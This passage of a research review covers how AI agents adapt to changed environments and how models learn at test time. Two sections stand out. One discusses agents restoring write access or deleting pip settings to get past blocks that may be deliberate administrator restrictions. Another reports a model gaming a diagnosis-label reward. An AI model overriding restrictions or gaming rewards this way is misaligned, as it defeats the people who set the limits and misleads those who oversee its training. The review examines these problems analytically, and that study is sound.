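| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 53% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 | 68% |

Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its original success, while GPT-5.4-mini lost well under half. Measured in points, Mistral-Large-3's drop was about half as large, but it started at only 21.1. The share lost seems the better measure here, although it is less reliable for models that start so low.

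Skill at the original tasks doesn't reliably predict adaptation by either measure. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but lower on the changed tasks (61.9% to 74.7%).

The table compares settings as well as models, because GPT-5.5 used high reasoning effort while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. DeepSeek still had the smallest loss on Endless Terminals, at 15.1 points, so a model can adapt fairly well without extended reasoning. All seven models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the best current agents may well do better.

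### Between noticing and fixing

An agent might fail a changed task because it never finds out what has changed, or because it knows but can't cope. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues added notes to the Endless Terminals instructions disclosing what had changed. Telling agents about the changes from the start recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models.

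The agents may still have noticed the change. GPT-5.5 reviewed the runs turn by turn and labelled how far each agent got. "Recognised" means the agent treated something as unexpected, "diagnosed" means it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" means a new method got past the obstacle. The last row gives the success rates on the same tasks.

| Stage reached on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
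|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models noticed trouble equally often. Grok's biggest drop came at the next step, working out the cause. This fits the finding that a description of the change helps so much.

In the 47.1% figure, a run counts as revised only if the new method worked. If Grok tried two different workarounds and both failed, the run doesn't count, even though Grok changed its plan. But Grok also retried a failed approach, or a superficial variation of it, at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

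Diagnosing what changed before revising a plan seems to help agents succeed. Grok completed 64% of the tasks when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis and 20% when it revised without one. The other six models showed the same pattern. Some of the gap may arise because changes with obvious causes are also easier to fix, so the figures don't prove that more diagnosis would lead to more success.

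GPT-5.5 made and selected the changes, judged how realistic they were, and labelled every run, including its own. The success rates come from fixed test scripts, so they don't depend on its judgement of the runs. The stage labels depend on both that judgement and what an agent writes down, so a model that explains little gives the judge less evidence of a diagnosis.

### Failures without an error message

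In the `nohup` example, the computer reports an error, so the agent has a sign that something is wrong. Some of AGNI's changes produce no error. In one task, much like the folder example, the agent must count the errors, warnings and information messages in some log files. AGNI stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero.

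In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified the zeros as suspicious, checked the raw bytes and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the stronger GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and then reported them as the answer.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares silent failures with visible ones. Agents answer questions about a simulated shop by chaining software tools, such as one that looks up the status of a refund. There are 327 tasks, each requiring at least five tool calls. The agent can't see the full list of 1,665 tools, so it has to search for tools as it goes.

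The researchers then blocked some of the tools that led to the answer, but always left at least one route open. When the agent searched for a blocked tool, it received one of three replacements: a tool that returned an error message, a tool with a related but different function, or a tool that appeared to work but returned a useless value, such as a refund status of "tuna".

Silent failures were the most harmful. Agents passed the false value into a later tool call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. They never passed on an error message this way. They almost always avoided the tools with a different function, presumably because the descriptions revealed the difference.

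With nothing blocked, GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly. This fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. The last figure probably overstates how much trouble the model has with replanning, because long routes are harder even when nothing is blocked. A version of the test that told the agent which tools were broken, like the notes that Singh and colleagues added, would help separate trouble with replanning from the difficulty of long routes.

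In failed runs with blocking, agents had already found a tool that would have moved them forward before 71.1% of their unhelpful calls, so finding an alternative was often not the obstacle. When an agent gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

In about 80% of its failures on blocked tasks, GPT-5.4 ended by saying it couldn't find the answer, although the prompt had stated that every task had a solution. When Gemini-3.5-Flash failed, it usually kept searching without making progress. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks cover only retail, with simulated faults and a search tool they designed themselves, so the percentages may not apply to real software.

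An agent can also ignore useful information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench, an earlier version of TB-2, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. Depending on the model, agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

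The difference was much larger in AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email through simulated apps. The help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of two agents from runs in which they saw the solution but didn't use it. That model found no case where an agent suspected the solution was a trap, and often the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, as soon as it found the solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it used the file in 53% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 37%. So the agent could use the information, but it often needed a prompt to consider it.

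An agent that ignores a planted solution may still have a plan that works, so it has less reason to change course than an agent whose plan has broken because it can't save its file. This may explain why agents recognised the change in most runs of the AGNI study, while many agents here passed over the solution. An error interrupts the plan, but an agent has to decide for itself whether an unexpected file or a strange value matters. Tests built mainly from visible errors may therefore make agents look more adaptive than they are.

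### More reasoning and different training

More reasoning between steps could help an agent work out what an observation means, and it seems to have helped GPT-5.4-mini. When Singh and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, while its success rate on the original tasks rose by only nine percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, but by similar amounts on both versions, so the gap between them in percentage points hardly shrank.

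Extra reasoning often helps, but it can't be relied on for every model or task. Kimi-2.6's score on the changed tasks peaked at 74.7% with medium effort and fell to 70.8% with high effort. In the experiments with planted solutions, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of the file in Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, but its use of the AppWorld command stayed near zero.

Singh and colleagues also tried to train the ability into Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task many times and learns from the better attempts. A variant called ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will show. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, and in the mixed sets, half were changed tasks made by AGNI.

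The table shows success on Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on. The last column is again the loss divided by the original success rate.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Loss in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
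| GRPO, changed tasks mixed with unrelated ordinary ones | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, every task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| The same, with the agent naming the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training raised scores on both the original and the changed tasks, but widened the gap between them in points. As a share of the original score, the loss stayed the same with GRPO and shrank somewhat with ECHO. Training on changed tasks reduced the loss by either measure, with almost no drop in scores on the original tasks.

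Having the agent choose a purpose for each command before acting (execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify) helped further. Diagnosis goes along with success, but rewarding it can make the agent less successful. One scheme gave a small bonus for new fixes that the model tried after a failure and a command labelled "diagnose" or "revise". The model then followed 88.2% of its failures with such a command, up from 31.5%, but far more of its commands failed, and its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. It had learned to use the labels that earned the bonus without getting better at finding the cause of a failure.

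The gains from training may also be narrow. The changed tasks used for training and testing came from the same pipeline, so the model may partly have learned the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to invent. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, the model's success rate on changed tasks was only 5.0% after training on both versions of every task, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training.

Ordinary training may do little for adaptation because it rewards an agent for finishing a task rather than for learning about its surroundings. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment that gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment with no task. It argues that rewarding task completion encourages narrow behaviour at the expense of mapping the environment.

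Engländer and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one model in two ways. The model's single-attempt success rate in AppWorld was 44% after training on AppWorld alone and 35% after training on a broader set of terminal tasks. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version did slightly better, and it was also more likely to use the planted solution. But none of the three methods they tried for training curiosity directly worked, such as removing files mid-run and putting them back.

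### A fault or a deliberate limit

Singh and colleagues count it as a successful adaptation if an agent restores write access to the read-only folder and finishes the job. The agent sees "permission denied" whether the folder became read-only by accident or an administrator locked it to protect the files inside. Restoring access is sensible in the first case, but in the second it overrides a decision the agent had no authority to change.

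Another AGNI task has the same ambiguity. The user asked the agent to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching the online index. The successful agent found the setting, deleted it and installed a package. The user had asked for this repair, so the agent had good grounds to act. Suppose instead that the user wanted a sales chart, the agent needed one missing package, and the company had switched off downloads for security. The agent could delete the setting with the same command, but the user might have had no right to authorise it.

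The `nohup` script is harder to classify. Instead of starting the server, it prints "Operation not permitted", which looks much like a rule against leaving servers running. The agent that started the server another way passed the test, but on a real computer it might have unknowingly defeated the purpose of such a rule.

An agent could sometimes tell whether a block was deliberate by looking for a comment in the settings file or a notice from the administrator. AGNI rules this out because its instructions forbid any hint of the change in comments or documentation. This keeps the test of discovery fair, but it also means that a careful agent couldn't find out. The GPT-5.5 judge records violations of rules stated in the task but is instructed not to infer unstated rules.

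If an agent can't tell, it can stop and ask, or look for a solution that leaves the block in place, such as saving the file in another folder that the user has approved. Tests of adaptation tend to penalise stopping. This is fair in *PlanBench-XL*, because the prompt states that a solution exists. Agents at work have no such assurance, and one that gives up as readily as GPT-5.4 would sometimes be right to do so.

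Agents' responses to the planted solutions are similarly ambiguous. Engländer and colleagues treat opening `solution.sh` as a sign of useful curiosity. That is reasonable for a programmer who finds that a colleague has already solved the problem, but in an exam it would be cheating. An agent that avoids such files may be inattentive, as their evidence suggests, but we can't tell from a success rate whether it is inattentive or scrupulous.

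Singh and colleagues recognise that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operational rules. They suggest that future tests include honeypots, which are tempting resources the agent should leave alone. Another option would be to build each blocked task twice, once with an accidental fault and once with a notice that the block is intentional. An agent should get past the accidental block but respect the intentional one. An agent that gets past both would do well on AGNI's changed tasks, so a high score there may partly reflect a willingness to override restrictions.

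## Whether models can learn in use and keep what they learn

The terminal agents that Singh and colleagues tested started each run afresh, so an agent that got past the blocked `nohup` command in one run had no advantage in the next. A system that updated its own weights could keep what it learned. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from image classifiers, which are simple enough to show why such learning helps and how it goes wrong.

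### Learning without answers

A classifier in use receives new pictures but no correct labels to learn from. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed learning from the model's own confidence instead. They had found that confident predictions were more often correct, and that models became less confident as noise or blur made pictures worse. Their method, also called Tent, therefore adjusts a model to be more confident about the pictures it is currently classifying.

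Tent measures confidence by entropy. If a model gives class *c* the probability *p_c*, the entropy of its prediction is

*H* = −Σ *p_c* ln *p_c*

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it considers every class equally likely.

Lowering entropy by changing all the weights could damage what the model learned in training, so Tent works only on the normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers that pass through a network:

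*x′* = γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers, and γ and β are the scale and shift set in training. For each batch of pictures, Tent recalculates μ and σ, makes its predictions, and then changes γ and β slightly to lower the entropy. The new γ and β take effect from the next batch. Together, γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested this on severely corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The original model got 40.8% of the pictures wrong. Recalculating the means and standard deviations reduced the error rate to 17.3%, and the full Tent method reduced it to 14.3%. So most of the gain came from the recalculation, which doesn't depend on the model's guesses.

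Tent also helped a model trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits, cutting its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. But it made a model trained on handwritten digits worse at reading house numbers, raising its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. That model was already wrong most of the time, so its own guesses were a poor guide for adapting it.

### How an error feeds itself

If a model assigns a 60% probability to a picture showing a dog and 40% to it showing a cat, the entropy of its prediction is 0.673 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If an update changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so the entropy falls by the same amount even if the animal is a cat, in which case the update has made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

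The direction of the update is also predictable. Let *p* be the probability of "dog" and let *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive when the model favours "dog" and negative when it favours "cat". A step of gradient descent on the entropy changes *z* by

η*z p*(1 − *p*)

where η is the step size. This always has the same sign as *z*, so the update pushes the model further towards whatever it already believes.

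With a single picture, the quickest way to lower the entropy of the prediction is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. Wang and colleagues guard against this by adjusting parameters shared across a batch of pictures, so that no picture gets its own correction. But the majority of pictures in a batch can then shift the predictions for the rest.

Suppose the model gives the three pictures in a batch "dog" probabilities of 60%, 60% and 45%, and can only add one common shift to all three values of *z*. Those values are 0.405, 0.405 and −0.201. The first two pictures each push the shift towards "dog" by 0.097, and the third pushes back by 0.050, so the average push is 0.048 towards "dog". If the model keeps updating on the same batch with a step size of 1, the shift passes 0.201 on the fourth update. The model then calls the third picture a dog as well, whatever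 it actually shows, and from then on all three push in the same direction.

Real models have many more parameters and see more varied pictures, but they can end up in the same state. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors build up during long use until the model assigns every input to one of just a few classes, which researchers call model collapse.

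### Starting again from the original weights

Two papers from 2023 gave good reason to doubt that test-time adaptation was as reliable as early results suggested. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* compared ten methods under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used inconsistent ones. Results depended heavily on the settings and on the model being adapted, and no method handled all the common kinds of distribution shift. *RDumb* tested methods on images whose corruption kept changing. Every method then in use collapsed in at least some of these tests and eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked better.

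A reset removes useful learning along with the errors. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset and took a long time to recover. Resets on a fixed timetable may also come while the model is still doing well or long after it has started to fail.

Their own method checks for signs of collapse by averaging the model's outputs over a batch and measuring how concentrated the result is on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets some layers to their original weights, starting with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets a larger share of the layers when the deviation is worse. For example, if the share is half and the network has 15 layers, it resets the last eight.

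Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest version of a benchmark with gradually changing corruptions. But their warning sign of collapse could be misleading in some places. If a wildlife camera photographed only deer for a week, a model that correctly labelled every picture "deer" would appear to have collapsed.

### When there is no time to adapt

In most tests of these methods, the model finishes adapting before it is shown the next picture. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) instead tested nine methods under time limits. It used 15 kinds of corrupted picture from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and 16 time limits, for a total of 240 tests of each method.

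In the strictest version, 64 new pictures arrive every 39.9 milliseconds. The original model takes 38.7 milliseconds to process them, so it barely keeps up. Tent takes 97.1 milliseconds, mostly to calculate its update after making its predictions. It misses pictures that arrive in the meantime, and these count as wrong. The table includes AdaBN, which only recalculates the means and standard deviations, and CMF, which was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited.

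| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time | Batches handled in time | Accuracy on those batches | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 31.7% | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

Tent more than doubled the model's accuracy on the pictures it handled, but the unchanged model still did better overall. To break even, Tent needed an accuracy of about 44% (18.2 ÷ 0.412) on the batches it handled.

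CMF came first in only 29 of the 240 tests and did worse than no adaptation in 79. The order of the methods returned almost to normal when the pictures arrived four times more slowly, and AdaBN was a clear improvement even under the strictest limit, so the results don't count against adaptation in general. But a method's accuracy in an untimed test is a poor guide to its value on, say, a moving robot.

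In another test that bears on whether the learning lasts, Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one extra second in total to adapt, after which the model had to continue with fixed parameters. Tent used up its second on about 18 of the 781 batches. Its accuracy was 32.1% while it was adapting and 0.1% afterwards, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. The running averages Tent had gathered in that short time were too unreliable to use once it stopped. A method called SHOT-IM kept the averages from training and held its accuracy at 32.2%. A model can therefore benefit from adapting without learning anything it can use later.

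These tests used one random seed and each method's default settings. The researchers shuffled the pictures and reset the model before each new corruption, so the tests left out the long, changing sequences in which collapse is most likely.

### An alarm that works without answers

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, regard adaptation as a way to postpone retraining, and they built an alarm for the point at which it is no longer enough. The alarm sounds when

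lower bound on the average error so far > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

For example, if the original model's error is at most 22% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the alarm sounds once the average error is almost certainly above 27%.

Without labels, the monitor can't count errors directly, so it estimates them from the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the highest probability in each prediction. Tent complicates this estimate because it reduces uncertainty whether or not the model is right. The monitor therefore keeps 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. After each update, it runs the model on them and finds the level of uncertainty that best separates right answers from wrong ones. If this separation carries over well enough to the new data, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20% with the study's settings.

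Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods. When they added severe noise to the pictures, it went off within 25 steps for all four. It did not go off on ordinary pictures, or on a series of satellite images where the error rose gradually but stayed within the tolerance. In a test with slowly increasing noise, Tent kept the error acceptable for longer, but the error still became unacceptable eventually.

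They also deliberately caused a collapse by making Tent's updates far too large. After a few updates, the model assigned every picture to one class, and the alarm went off soon afterwards. This is encouraging, because a collapsed model is confident about nearly everything. The alarm probably worked because the labelled examples showed that most of the model's confident answers were now wrong.

The monitor has other weaknesses. With methods that change only a network's last layer, uncertainty was a poor guide and the alarm failed to sound under severe noise, although a different signal worked better. The alarm also responds to the average error since the start, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error is 20% for 100 batches and then jumps to 60%. Even if every correct answer were known, the average would take 22 more batches to pass 27%. After 1,000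 good batches, it would take 213. Schirmer and colleagues accept that such delays may be too long where a late warning does much more harm than a false one.

### Training on a single puzzle

Language models can also change their weights in response to the problem they are given, which researchers call test-time training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used it on puzzles from the original ARC benchmark. These puzzles, unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3, each show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

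A few pairs are not enough to train on, so the system makes more by rotating, reflecting or resizing the grids. It trains a small adapter on these pairs and then attempts the puzzle. Researchers normally choose the transformations and training settings by hand. Zweiger and colleagues had the model choose them by writing a short set of instructions called a self-edit.

The model first practised on 11 puzzles. It wrote 15 self-edits for each puzzle, and the system trained a separate copy of the model on each self-edit. The researchers reinforced the self-edits that led to a correct answer. They then tested the model on eight new puzzles with five self-edits each, for a total of 40 attempts.

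| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Examples in the context, no change to the weights | 0% |
| Self-edits without practice | 20% |
| Self-edits after practice | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

The rise from 8 to 29 successes out of 40 is large, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings, so the 100% in the last row was guaranteed. The model could choose only from a fixed set of transformations and settings. It was also tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters, and couldn't solve any of the puzzles from its context. The experiment shows that a model can learn to direct its own training, but a model that already learns well from its context might gain much less.

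The model also practised before the test, with the right answers available. A deployed model could use what it had practised, but to get better at writing self-edits it would need feedback on which ones had worked.

### Putting a passage into the weights

In their other experiment, Zweiger and colleagues tried to store facts in the weights of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on short encyclopedia-style passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. Here a self-edit is a list of statements that follow from the passage, and the model trains on both the list and the passage. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

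| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after practice in writing them | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. Restating the content in many ways helped much more. With practice, the model wrote statements that were slightly more useful for its own training than those written by GPT-4.1, a far stronger model.

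Even so, it answered fewer than half of the questions. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model can understand them fully when they are in its context. For a single short passage, then, keeping the text in context is far more effective than training the model on it. Training becomes more attractive when there is too much text to fit in the context.

The researchers also gave the model one passage after another, updating its weights each time and retesting it on all the earlier passages. Its performance on those passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The researchers hadn't included any protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline for future methods rather than a limit on what is possible.

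### Why new learning erases old

A model with only two weights can show how catastrophic forgetting happens. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and training has set both weights to 1, which gives the correct answer of 2 for an old example with inputs (1, 1). The model is then trained on a new example with inputs (1, 0) and answer 3. Because the second input is 0, this training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it predicts 4 for the old one instead of 2.

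The model could get both examples right with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1. Gradient descent didn't find these weights because it was reducing the error on only the new example. It would find them if training included the old example as well.

One common remedy for forgetting is to mix old training material with new. Transformer reports that AI companies do this, and that it prevents a model from forgetting old information entirely. It is expensive for a large model, because the developer has to keep the old material and train on it again. A deployed model that learned this way would need access to a good sample of its original training data.

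Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights. In the example, training could minimise

(*w*₁ − 3)² + λ(*w*₁ − 1)²

where the first term is the error on the new example and the second pulls *w*₁ back towards its old value. A larger λ makes the pull stronger.

| λ | *w*₁ after training | Error on the new example | Error on the old example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
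| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty needs no old data, but here it only moves the error from one example to the other. It works better in large networks, where some weights matter much less than others to what the model has already learned. Lim and colleagues estimate how important each parameter was under earlier conditions and pull the important ones back more strongly.

They also vary the strength of the pull, making it proportional to the square of the share of inputs that the adapted and original models classify differently. At 20% disagreement, the pull is 4% of its maximum, and at 80% disagreement it is 64%. The idea is that a model in very difficult conditions should rely more on what it learned from earlier conditions.

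A third approach keeps the old weights and stores new learning elsewhere. Transformer compares this to the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Titans, the design with separate memory parameters, similarly updates those parameters when something surprising happens.

In the two-weight example, an adapter could store the change "+2" for *w*₁ separately. The model would handle the new example with the adapter switched on, and could still handle the old one with it switched off. But the system would need a way to determine when to use the adapter. This may be easy if each customer or document has its own adapter. It is harder for an agent that has learned a thousand small lessons, several of which may apply to the same task.

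### Weights or notes

An agent that learns that /workspace is read-only could store that fact in its weights or in a note. The note seems better in nearly every way for this kind of lesson. The choice is less obvious for lessons that are hard to put into words or that the agent needs all the time.

| | Notes that the agent rereads | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to write, but every reading takes computing power | Expensive to make, but nothing to read afterwards |
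| Capacity | Limited by what the agent can find and fit into its context | Larger, but new lessons can damage old ones |
| Undoing a lesson | Delete or correct the text | Remove an adapter, or restore older weights and lose later lessons too |
| Spread of errors | Sessions that load the note | Possibly any task, for everyone who uses those weights |

In the experiments by Zweiger and colleagues, training on one self-edit and testing the result took 30 to 45 seconds. Writing a sentence in a file takes far less time. But an agent that loads a 200-token note in each of 10,000 sessions reads two million tokens in total, and most of those sessions may have nothing to do with the folder. A lesson that is useful in nearly every session is a better candidate for the weights.

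According to Transformer, several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, enough for many books. But notes kept in the context can only hold what somebody can write down. For example, a classifier that has adjusted to fog couldn't have stored that adjustment as a sentence, or read the sentence. Weight changes also have limits. Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

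If an administrator makes /workspace writable again, the agent or its user can undo the lesson by deleting the line that records the restriction. If the restriction were stored in the agent's weights, removing it would take more training, which could disturb other knowledge. Resetting the model is reliable but discards everything learned since the saved version, as Lim and colleagues found with classifiers. Separate adapters avoid this as long as the developer doesn't merge them into the main weights.

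**Spread of errors.** Suppose the folder was read-only for ten minutes, and the agent recorded this in a file as a permanent rule. A person can find the mistake by reading the file. If the agent trained on the mistake instead, it might become reluctant to save files in other folders too, and nobody could see the cause by looking at the weights. The risk is greater when many people share a model. Transformer points out that if a chatbot updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough well-meant corrections could make it forget its original training.

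A false note can also lead to more false notes, because an agent that accepts it will act on it and may then write others that assume it is true. Tent's mistakes reinforce themselves in a similar way, but here the chain of reasoning is in plain text, so a person can trace it back to the first false note.

The two kinds of storage also work together. An agent could keep new lessons as notes, and its developer could later train the model on those that proved correct and widely useful. This would be slower than learning directly in the weights, but somebody could check each lesson before it became hard to remove.

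### Meeting the same problem again

A system that has kept what it learned should do better when the same problem returns. Lim and colleagues designed two of their tests to check this. In one, they chose four corruptions on which the original classifier scored less than 10%, and ran through all four 20 times. A model that retains what it learned should start each later round ahead of where it started the first, but a full reset removes that advantage. The repetition also gives errors 20 times as long to build up, so the test measures both the benefit of retention and the risk of collapse.

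A comparable test for a language agent would need to control for differences in task difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of tasks the first time it encounters a read-only folder and in 80% the second time. If an identical agent without the notes succeeds in 65% of the second group of tasks, the notes account for only 15 of the 30 points of improvement. The agent may also improve in ways that its success rate doesn't measure, for example by finding another folder after one command instead of six.

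Testers would also want to vary the problem. They could make a different folder read-only to see whether the agent had learned something general, or make the original folder writable again to see whether the agent detected the change. They should include some tasks unrelated to folders, because learning one lesson is of little use if it makes the agent worse at everything else.

The evidence for language models covers parts of this. The experiment with successive passages measured how much a model forgot, but didn't test whether it learned a second, similar passage more easily. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning. Successive levels of a game share many of their rules, so this is good evidence that a current model can benefit from earlier related problems within one session. But the harness only had to preserve what was useful in that game,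 while an agent that works for months has to choose which lessons to keep, find the right one later, and notice when a lesson is out of date.

For these reasons, the number of notes an agent writes is a poor measure of how much it learns. To find out whether the skills that models saved in the harness study improved their play, the researchers would need to have the models play again without those skills.

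### What deployed models do

In January 2026, Transformer reported that the weights of frontier models, the most capable available, don't change after deployment. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is retrieving information about earlier chats from a separate database. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose main character can't form new memories and so tattoos clues on his body.

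Customers can change the weights of some commercial models in a limited way. For example, Google's Vertex AI platform lets them train adapters for Gemini models. This gives a company a model suited to its work, but a person decides when to train it and on what, and the model learns nothing more until someone trains it again.

Developers can also save data from a model's use and train the next model on it, which Niu and colleagues don't count as learning at test time. If a company released a new version trained this way every week, its users might feel that the model was learning from them, even though each version stayed fixed until the next release.

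Learning in use is more common outside language models, although Kriuk thinks many of the systems that do it fail his test for adaptiveness. A narrow system that learns in use has less to forget than a model that people use for programming, translation and medical questions.

Some observers doubt that general models need to change their weights in use. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted by Transformer, calls continual learning a distraction that appeals to researchers because it is a hard algorithmic problem. He expects larger systems to produce results indistinguishable from human learning without it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that LLMs would transform society even if they never learned continually. Mowshowitz could be right even if Lambert is wrong, because a technology can change a great deal of work even if people have to teach it the same things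 repeatedly.
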